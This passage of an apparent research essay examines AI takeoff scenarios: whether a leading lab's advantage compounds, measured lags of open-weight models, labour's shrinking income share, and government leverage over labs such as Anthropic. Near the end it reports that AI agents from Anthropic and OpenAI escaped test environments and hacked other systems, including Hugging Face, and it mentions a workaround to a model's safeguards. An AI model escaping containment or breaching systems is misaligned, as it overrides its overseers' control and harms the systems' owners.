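The upper end of the range comes from a short calculation. Software progress currently adds about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, and Sytsma supposes that automated research makes it four times as fast, which adds three times as much again. He counts half of this as useful to the wider economy and assumes that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying:

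*0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53*

He rounds this down to 0.5. The assumption that a quarter survives copying is a simplification, and it largely settles the question the model is meant to investigate. If only a tenth survived, the upper end would be about 0.21, and the feedback would be positive in 41 percent of draws. Strictly speaking, the calculation also gives the speed at which a gap opens, which equals the feedback only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

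The learning effect and the effect of technology on deployment are even less certain. Sytsma draws a value between 0 and 1 for each because no historical data exist. At their averages of 0.5, their product is 0.25, far above the example's threshold of 0.04. The ranges therefore favour a growing lead even without self-reinforcing AI progress.

The model also keeps the strength of copying constant as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if followers copied more strongly when they were further behind, a lead that grows without limit in the current model would level off at a large but finite size. The model omits alliances and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI.

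He also tested what a follower could do about a growing lead, using the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap. The follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing power and supply chains and reduces how much the leader learns from using its AI. At medium strength, it prevents the gap in 6 percent of the runs with positive feedback in AI progress and in 68 percent of those without it. When it fails, it delays the gap by about one year in the first group and five in the second. A milder policy uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. It prevents the gap in less than 1 percent of the first group and about 15 percent of the second.

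The 68 percent figure comes from only about 80 runs, and the 6 percent partly reflects how weak the medium policy is. It lowers the feedback by just 0.04, so a draw of 0.30 becomes 0.26 and the lead keeps growing. A policy that stopped the leader's AI from speeding up its research would do much better. In the runs with positive feedback, the strongest version of the policy tested here prevents about 25 percent of extreme gaps if the follower acts early, but about 12 percent if it waits for a fivefold gap.

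Real export controls on AI chips target a follower, since the United States uses them to hold back China. In Sytsma's model, such controls would make the technology and hardware gaps shrink more slowly. A follower could hold back the leader this way only if it controlled a supply the leader could not replace.

### Leads measured so far

The best public data compare closed models with downloadable, open-weight ones. Researchers count the months since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such comparisons, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports one made on 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examines hacking ability. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, assessed a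 leading Chinese model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Date | Measured by | What they compared | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open models, general ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models, general ability | 4 months |
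| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |

The lag has no clear trend over this period, but it was longer in the early years of chatbots. By SemiAnalysis's scores, open models overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI released it in March 2023. They matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by that December, within about seven months. In hacking, UK AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

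Some observers expected the gap to close completely. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend in one popular index until the gap reached zero on that date, but it also found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

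The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The lag can also be longer in hacking, where a lead might matter most, than in general ability. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was far behind the newest closed models at hacking.

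Since the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, these figures also roughly measure the gap between the two countries. DW reported in August 2026 that China had narrowed its lag from as much as five years to a few months, despite American restrictions on advanced chips and amid accusations that Chinese firms had stolen intellectual property. So the restrictions have not kept Chinese models far behind, although the gap might have been smaller without them. They may limit how many copies of a model China can run more than they limit how good its best model is.

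A lead can stay the same in months while growing in ability. Mozilla found that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a leader 4.4 months ahead can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as a follower can. If the doubling time were three months, as Chan and colleagues report, the same lead would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the average gap was 7 points in late 2025 and 8 points in the first months of 2026. Mozilla found a gap of 5 points on 1 September and noted that the gap resets with each round of releases. These numbers do not show that a lead helps the leader pull further ahead, but they cover less than a year and only include released models.

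Even a steady gap could matter for research. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues implied that each point on this index made researchers very roughly 9 percent more productive. A team with an eight-point lead would then be about twice as productive as a similar team using the best open model. If the true figure were 15 percent per point, it would be about three times as productive. Whether this makes the lead grow depends on how much of the extra progress followers can copy. So far, they seem to have copied enough to stay within a few months of the leader.

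Learning from users may make copying less effective. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from the people who use them. A follower can study a finished model but cannot easily obtain millions of private conversations. This is the learning effect in Sytsma's model. If it is strong, selling AI widely could lengthen a lead as well as expose it to copying.

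### Measurements that would settle the question

The most important lead is between the two best labs, including their unreleased models. An independent tester could give both labs' internal models the same private tests every few months and record when each lab first reached a given score. If the doubling time of capability halves and the lead in months also halves, the leader's relative advantage in capability is unchanged. If the lead shrinks by less than half, that advantage has grown.

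Kokotajlo's retraction suggests it would also be useful to know what share of a lab's progress comes from its own secrets. A lab could estimate this by training a model with only published methods and measuring how far it falls short of the lab's best model. If the gap were small, a rival could catch up quickly without spying.

A lab could test more directly whether Sytsma's feedback makes a lead grow or shrink. It could give some of its research teams its newest internal model and others the best model a rival has, assign them the same projects and equal computing power, and compare their progress. It would then need to weigh the first group's advantage against the time a rival takes to copy that group's results. Repeating this every few months would show whether better AI was widening the gap faster than copying was closing it.

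Computing power needs to be measured separately from model quality, because if two labs have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies has an advantage. Regular counts of the advanced chips that each lab and country controls would show the size of this gap, and whether the leader was using its income to build the kind of hardware advantage that Sytsma describes.

Davidson's condition is the simplest to check, since governments publish figures for economic output. The United States' share of world output would have to rise from about a quarter to more than half before it could outgrow the rest of the world on its own. In a slow takeoff, that rise would appear in the national accounts years before it was complete. If output were doubling every few months, the statistics could arrive too late for anyone to act on them.

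## Does income shift from workers to owners of capital?

A country can outgrow its rivals while most of its people gain little. National income is divided between the labour share, which people earn by working, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and company shares. If machines replace workers, the capital share could rise a great deal, although that alone does not make workers poorer.

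### Replacing workers or needing them

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can swap workers for machines. If it is 2, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 20 percent more machines per worker. The standard formula is

*Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)*

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* sets the importance of capital. The elasticity is 1/(1 − *r*). If machines and workers each earn what the last unit of them adds to output, the capital share is *aK^r* divided by everything inside the square brackets.

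Suppose *a* is 1/3 and each worker starts with one unit of capital, so the capital share is 33 percent. Capital per worker then rises 100-fold. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5 and *K^r* rises from 1 to 10. The capital share becomes (10/3) / (10/3 + 2/3), or 83 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, *K^r* falls to 0.01 and the capital share drops to about 0.5 percent.

| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Wages | Total income of capital owners |
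|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.2 times as high | 98% lower |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 2 | 83% | 4 times as high | 40 times as high |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is low, extra machines are nearly worthless because there is nobody to use them. When it is high, owners gain far more than workers, but wages quadruple.

More than half a century of research suggests that capital has not been a close substitute for labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, December 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this to be true in the United States. Trammell and Patel expect AI to change this, because robots that can do all the work stay useful however many there are.

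### A smaller share of a larger economy

Workers' total income is the size of the economy multiplied by the labour share. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) calculates how far the share could fall without making workers worse off as a group. It assumes that without AI, the economy would grow 2 percent a year per person and workers would get 60 percent of it. If AI raised growth to 5 percent, the labour share could fall to about 45 percent over ten years and workers would have the same total income as without AI. With 10 percent growth, it could fall to 28 percent.

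In the post's most extreme case, growth is 10 percent and the labour share drops to 22.9 percent. Workers' total income is about 19 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP makes up the difference. After paying for the transfer, capital owners still have nearly four times what they would have had without AI. Workers keep their living standards but receive a much smaller share of total income.

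The calculation works only if growth speeds up as jobs are lost. If growth stayed at 2 percent while the labour share fell to 45 percent, workers would be a quarter worse off. Even if workers' total income rises, some of them can still lose. An illustrator who loses her job gains nothing from a pay rise for electricians.

### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines how the timing could go wrong. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, producing anything takes many different tasks, and machines can do a growing share of them.

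Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, but it also pushes them down by crowding workers into the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Investment in more machines raises wages because the machines produce more of everything else, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to the pace of automation.

In one example, there are ten units of capital for every worker, and each unit can do as much as a worker on any task that machines can handle. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They start to fall sharply at around 83 percent and end up about 85 percent lower. By the time machines can do 91 percent of tasks, workers are no longer scarce and earn the same as a unit of capital. Most of the automation happens while wages are rising, so years of good pay would not prove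 that workers were safe from a later fall in wages.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | How quickly machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise along with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
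| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, but never all | They collapse early and start growing again around year 9 |

After the collapse in the baseline AGI scenario, the economy settles into growth of 18 percent a year, doubling about every four years. Wages stay flat at a little over a third of their starting level, given the values used in the simulation.

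The speed of automation matters most when some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh's formulas give the following long-run wage growth for different speeds:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages fall to the level of machines |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9 percent a year. Above that rate, investment cannot keep up. The 9 percent threshold follows from Korinek and Suh's assumption that capital is very productive, and it is not an estimate for a real economy. If investment could support growth of only 4 percent a year, wage growth would start to slow once automation passed 2 percent a year. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) therefore warns that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if full automation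 never comes.

If AI can eventually do everything, a slower takeoff only postpones the collapse in wages, although twenty years give workers more time to prepare than five. Scarce land or minerals could also hurt workers in a slow takeoff. When Korinek and Suh assume that such resources earn a tenth of national income in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. But wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs, such as those of judges and priests, for people.

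### What work earns after full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more reassuring about wages, but not about the labour share. It argues that people would still earn something after AGI because computing power is scarce. If doing an hour of a translator's work takes $30 of computing, an employer saves money by hiring a translator at any wage below $30.

He also argues that total wages could not fall below their pre-AGI level. Any representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as such a group did before AGI. If they would earn more there than in the AI economy, the economy would be wasting their labour, which does not happen in a perfectly competitive market.

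This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh because the two papers compare AGI with different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing power, and his model includes no other machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation equal those in an economy where machines do nothing. Workers today earn much more than that because they have tractors, lorries and software. Workers who moved to a zone without AI would have to take such equipment, and its owners might prefer to rent it to the AI economy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other scarce resources limit production, though he expects AI to make more of those resources available.

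The labour share shrinks in any case as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all existing computers together perform about 10^21. Four billion workers at 10^17 each would perform 4 × 10^26. Computing power would have to double about 19 times to match them, and after another seven doublings workers would get less than 1 percent of income. If computing power doubled every year, this would take about 26 years. But it could happen much sooner if AI needs far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

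How wages change depends on what is holding automation back. If AI can already do the work but chips are scarce, total wages rise smoothly as firms automate one task after another. If chips are plentiful but automation needs a better algorithm, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay. A takeoff driven by software alone could cause these sudden cuts, unless the leading lab had too few chips to serve the whole economy, in which case the shortage would protect workers for a while.

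Other economists doubt that people will lose every essential job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that one essential physical task that machines can never do would keep labour's share of income above zero. If that task accounts for a fifth of the value of production, and its share of spending stays fixed, workers keep a fifth of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that checking AI's work could be the lasting bottleneck.

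### Why bottlenecks slow the shift

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back growth for a long time. He calls them weak links, because a product is only as good as the worst-performed step in making it. The computer industry's share of American value added has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent since the mid-1980s, because computer prices fell about as fast as use grew.

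Weak links can also raise pay. Radiologists earn more than they did in 2016, and there are more of them, even though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that year that hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of their job, so better software makes the rest of it more valuable. Jones expects Uber drivers to do worse, because a self-driving car does everything they do.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much GDP would rise if AI could do an unlimited amount of some tasks but not others. Work that people could do remotely at a computer earns about a third of GDP. If machines could do an infinite amount of that work, GDP would rise by only about 18 percent with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, the value they prefer, and by 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5.

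In these simulations, capital's eventual share of income depends on whether the last few tasks still need people. It goes to 100 percent if machines can eventually do everything, falls to zero if 3 percent of tasks always need people, and stays near 37 percent if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking without ever disappearing. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth figures during that time which case was under way.

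A second version of the model assumes the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030, and output explodes around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts even faster growth, of at least 30 percent by 2040 compared with the model's 13 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, which they call a "heroic measurement".

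Restrepo and Jones differ mainly over whether any essential work will still need people, and for how long. Even in Jones's model, all income goes to capital if AI surpasses people at everything. If people are still needed for a few essential tasks, those who can do them could become very well paid.

### Who would own the machines

A high capital share does not by itself make incomes unequal. If everyone held equal stakes in a fund that owned all the world's capital, a capital share of 100 percent would give everyone the same income. The economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel expect extreme inequality because ownership is already so concentrated.

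American households' holdings of listed shares in 2023 show how concentrated it is:

| Wealth group | Share of listed stocks |
|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54% |
| Next 9 percent | 39% |
| Next 40 percent | 6% |
| Poorest 50 percent | 1% |

If all income came from capital and people owned it in these proportions, the average household in the poorest half would receive one fiftieth of the mean income. The economy would have to grow 50-fold for that household to receive today's mean income, which would take about 24 years at 18 percent annual growth.

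Many families' main asset is a house, which isn't used to make robots or run data centres. Trammell and Patel expect the best returns to come from young private companies built around AI, which ordinary savers often cannot buy into. The sultan of Oman can own part of xAI directly, but an American cannot do so through a normal workplace pension. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. Savers get some exposure to private AI companies through listed companies such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

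Inheritance would then matter more than it does now. Young people without rich parents can currently build up wealth by working and saving. Once nobody needed their labour, their wealth would depend on what their parents passed on. Trammell and Patel argue that small differences in wealth would compound, because rich people tend to save more and have access to better investments. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Poor countries would face a similar problem, since their main way of catching up with rich ones has been to combine imported machines with cheap labour.

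Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital, so that owners cannot escape it by moving their investments. In January 2026 additions to the essay, they clarify that wages could still be very high in absolute terms under full automation. They also concede that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would do less damage to investment. However, it would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

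### Objections from Albrecht and Mowshowitz

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income but objects that a rise to 70 percent is very different from a rise to 100. For that share to reach 100 percent, people would have to keep investing forever, however many machines they already had. They would do that only if the return always covered depreciation and compensated them for waiting.

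Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2 and a year's output initially equals the value of all capital. The formula then gives a return on capital that starts at 33 percent and never drops below 11 percent, no matter how much capital there is. If savers need a return of 8 percent to keep investing, they never stop, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. If they need 20 percent, they stop after capital has grown about sixfold, and capital's share settles at 56 percent.

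Rapid AI progress raises the return that savers need, because it makes last year's chips obsolete. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year. But the better chips that replace it may also earn more.

His second objection is that workers would end up paying a capital tax. In the same economy, suppose capital has grown 100-fold and savers will accept no less than the return they now get. A 4 percent tax on capital income would eventually shrink the capital stock by 36 percent. Wages would fall by a sixth, and giving workers all the tax revenue would cover only four fifths of their loss.

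That result assumes that savers won't accept any lower return and that workers still earn substantial wages. If people would rather keep investing at a slightly lower return than spend their wealth, owners pay part of the tax. If workers already earn next to nothing, they have little pay to lose. Albrecht's warning therefore applies mainly to the transition, when most families still live on their wages.

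Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but considers the assumptions absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep control of the AIs, that AIs will not own the capital, and that courts will enforce today's property rights in a transformed world. If AIs could own property and invest better than people, they would soon own nearly everything.

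Mowshowitz also thinks Albrecht is wrong to ask how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it has already done so. He argues that if voters stayed in charge, the economy would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. He does not object to someone else owning a galaxy as long as that wealth does not give them power over others, which is a demanding condition.

### More equal wages, less equal wealth

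AI may narrow the gap in pay while widening the gap in wealth. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund study, uses British data on 28,588 workers. About 60 percent of workers around the 90th percentile of income are in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, compared with 15 percent around the 10th. High earners also own more shares.

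The study uses an economic model that incorporates these patterns and measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 100, when one person has everything. In the model, AI lowers the wage Gini by 1.73 points because it replaces some well-paid work and productivity gains raise low pay. It raises the wealth Gini by 7.18 points because returns on capital go up. When the model is calibrated to earlier automation, which mostly replaced routine jobs, the wage Gini rises by 2.05 points and the wealth Gini by 6.89.

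A solicitor could therefore lose part of her salary but gain more than that from her investments, while a cleaner gets a small pay rise and owns nothing that gains in value. The fall in wage inequality is less certain than the rise in wealth inequality, because the pay gap narrows less or not at all if AI mostly helps highly paid people do their jobs better.

Rockall and colleagues also tested a 15 percent capital tax in a version of the model where firms choose how much AI to adopt. The tax lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth by 3.7 points but cut output by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent. This result supports Albrecht's concern. However, the main estimates assume that AI spreads about as widely as earlier automation did, so they describe a much milder change than a takeoff.

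### Early owners, late savers and taxes

A fast takeoff favours people who already own the assets AI needs. If AI suddenly became able to do most office work while new chip factories took years to build, owners of existing chips could charge very high prices. Korinek and Suh expect such high returns to last only until enough new computing power exists. People who bought shares after share prices had jumped would benefit less, because those prices would already reflect the expected profits.

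In a fast takeoff, workers would have little time to become owners. Someone who saves $6,000 a year at a 7 percent return has about $12,000 after two years, which earns about $870 a year, and about $246,000 after twenty years, which earns about $17,000 a year. The larger income would not replace most salaries, but it could pay for a good part of a modest household's needs.

But owning AI assets early does not guarantee wealth. A new algorithm can make a leading lab's model worthless, and a government can take over a data centre. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the profit from past inventions went to owners of complementary assets, not to the inventors. A fast takeoff could therefore ruin some AI investors and enrich the owners of power stations or suitable land, while people with no assets would have no chance of such gains.

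Taxing capital is also easier when change is slow. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a 5 percent return, it takes about a decade for the second country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. At a 100 percent return, it takes a year. A parliament that could correct a badly designed tax within ten years might not finish debating one within a year.

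A slow takeoff does not automatically spread ownership, because rich people can use the extra time to invest too. If a wealthy family earns 8 percent a year on its investments, an ordinary family earns 5 percent, and both reinvest their returns, the ratio between their fortunes more than doubles in 30 years. Wages may also lag behind output, as they did for decades in early industrial Britain, a period that historians call Engels' pause. A slow takeoff gives workers a better chance of becoming owners only if they earn enough to save and can buy assets that benefit from AI.

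### What the American figures show

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported that December. Gross domestic income is everything that people and firms earn from production in the country. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the employee share is below half.

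The other 50.4 percent includes self-employed people's earnings, taxes on production, and depreciation (the value that equipment loses each year), as well as profit. If a data centre earns just enough to replace its ageing chips, that money counts as income from capital even though its owners are no richer. Heavy spending on chips that lose value quickly can therefore lower labour's measured share without enriching their owners.

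Labor's share of income also began to fall too early for AI to be the main cause. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the capital share in American business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, but ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022. AI may have added to the decline in labor's share since then, but the overall share does not show by how much.

The employment figures are more suggestive. In November 2026 Axios described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

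Firms that let AI do the work of junior staff would be expected to stop hiring them. But April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's launch, and even in early 2025, experienced developers in one randomised trial worked more slowly with AI than without it. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. AI may still have reduced hiring before it could replace anyone, if some employers stopped hiring because they expected it to do the work later.

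The missing jobs, about 1 percent of American payroll employment, explain little of the long fall in labour's share. Even if each job paid twice the average wage, and each new employee added no more to output than their pay, filling them all would raise the labour share by only about half a percentage point. That would return the 2026 figure to roughly 50 percent, but it is small compared with a nine-point rise in the capital share.

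Economists disagree on the answer. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a Wall Street Journal survey in which prominent economists split almost evenly three ways on whether AI was already reducing employment.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Firms' spending on AI would help show whether it replaces workers or complements them. If the price of AI falls tenfold relative to wages and the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is 2, the ratio of firms' AI spending to their wage bill should rise tenfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, the ratio should fall by about two thirds. Spending will rise at first in either case as firms discover what AI can do, so researchers would have to look at firms that have used it for several years.

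To separate AI's effect on hiring from that of interest rates and other causes, researchers could compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times. If hiring fell after each firm's adoption date, and not in all firms at once, AI would be the likely cause. Britain's new AI Economics Institute may be able to do this, since more than thirty employers have agreed to share data on how they use AI. Researchers would also need to follow the people those firms did not hire, because graduates who find equally good jobs elsewhere have not lost out to AI, while those who settle for much lower pay may have.

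Average wages would be a poor warning sign, because in Korinek and Suh's model they can rise until shortly before they collapse. Better signs would be the share of tasks that still need a person and whether people who lose one kind of work find other work that pays as much.

None of this would show who receives the income that workers lose. To show that, governments would need to publish data on who owns AI companies, including private ones, by household wealth, and count stakes held through pension funds. If the poorest half of households still owned about 1 percent of these companies after several years of rapid growth, even a slow takeoff would not be turning workers into owners.

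## Can governments keep the upper hand?

A government can tax AI companies, or make them publish who owns them, only if the companies have to obey it. It also has to be safe from other governments with better AI. A fast takeoff makes both harder, because a lab may outpace the officials who supervise it, and a rival country may gain an advantage before anyone can respond.

### Force, law, electricity and land

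States start in the stronger position. A frontier lab's enormous data centres need permits and hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Its staff are subject to some country's criminal law, and customs officers can hold its chips at the border. A government can use all these powers without understanding how AI works.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the American government to go further and take charge. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The project need not involve literal nationalisation. The labs might become contractors like Boeing, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the state. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

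His reasons were that private companies cannot keep Chinese spies out on their own, and that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He also thought ordinary regulation might suit a slower takeoff, but not a year in which the situation changes every week and leaders must act on ambiguous evidence.

A government AI project could start late, as the atomic bomb project did. Einstein's letter about the bomb reached President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. A fast takeoff would be over before a similar delay ended.

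As of December 2026 the labs are still separate private companies, though his deadline has not passed. The American government has become their customer and regulator, and Anthropic's opponent in court. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). A minority stake would bring in dividends but would not let officials decide what a lab builds.

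Some people want full public ownership of AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) disagrees and notes that every major technological revolution has prompted similar demands.

Nationalisation would move power from a few executives to a government that already commands the army. Aschenbrenner trusts that the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders would restrain that government, as they have for centuries. But the generals' refusal would be a weaker restraint if AI replaced soldiers.

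### What a government might not know

These powers help only if officials know what a lab has built, and officials depend largely on the companies to tell them what unreleased models can do. Testing also takes time. If a ministry needs six months to test a model and decide how to respond, its findings will still be useful when capability doubles every year, but badly out of date when it doubles every month.

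Rapid progress could also make a lab indispensable to a government. An army that falls out with its supplier might keep the model it has. If capability doubled every year, that model would still be about 70 percent as capable as the newest one after six months. If capability doubled every month, it would be less than 2 percent as capable, and the army would be under great pressure to accept the lab's terms unless a second lab was close behind.

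A lab's strength comes partly from employing people whom a government could not easily replace. Once AI did most of the research, a government that seized the computers and models would need far fewer of those people. A lab's bargaining power might therefore peak shortly before full automation, if the AI would work for whoever took it over.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next.

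On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it comply.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Six months later, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it.

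The federal appeals court in Washington then sided with the government, voting two to one in September to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Earlier, the court had weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of vital AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

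The state could punish a leading lab severely, but it had not forced the lab to change its terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, a strong threat because rival labs had comparable models. Yet his department kept negotiating right after the ban, telling Anthropic that "we are very close here", and by August the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work. The government evidently did not regard the other vendors as perfect substitutes.

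Lin's order also describes how little control Anthropic has over a model after delivery. The company has no back door into the military's version of Claude, cannot see how the military uses it and cannot technically enforce the usage policy. Its leverage comes mainly from models it has not yet supplied, which matter more when AI progress is fast.

### Orders that take hours and rulings that take months

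On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both models for every customer. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers, had apparently reported the workaround. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

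This is the clearest evidence from 2026 that a state can stop a lab from selling its best product, and it took only one letter. But the model was on public sale, so outsiders could examine it. Amazon would have been much less likely to find a flaw in a system that Anthropic used only for its own research. A lab can also keep using a model internally after withdrawing it from customers, although an order that covers foreign staff could slow the lab's work.

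Thompson thinks conflict between Anthropic and the government was inevitable. He argues that even if this model was not powerful enough to justify drastic action, a later one will be.

Courts work much more slowly than the officials who issue such orders. Lin ruled six months after the February ban. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three months, it quadrupled while Anthropic waited. In a fast takeoff, a company or citizen could win a case against the government too late for the ruling to matter. The state might keep the upper hand over labs while presidents and ministers escaped control by courts and parliaments.

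European regulators face a similar delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was public knowledge by mid-August, more than three and a half months before the Reuters report.

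A fine of 3 percent of turnover equals about eleven days' sales. Exclusion from the European market would hurt a lab far more, but mainly if it still depended on its customers. A lab racing through an intelligence explosion might give up European sales to keep its research going. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers also argue that the law's research exemption covers the tests in question.

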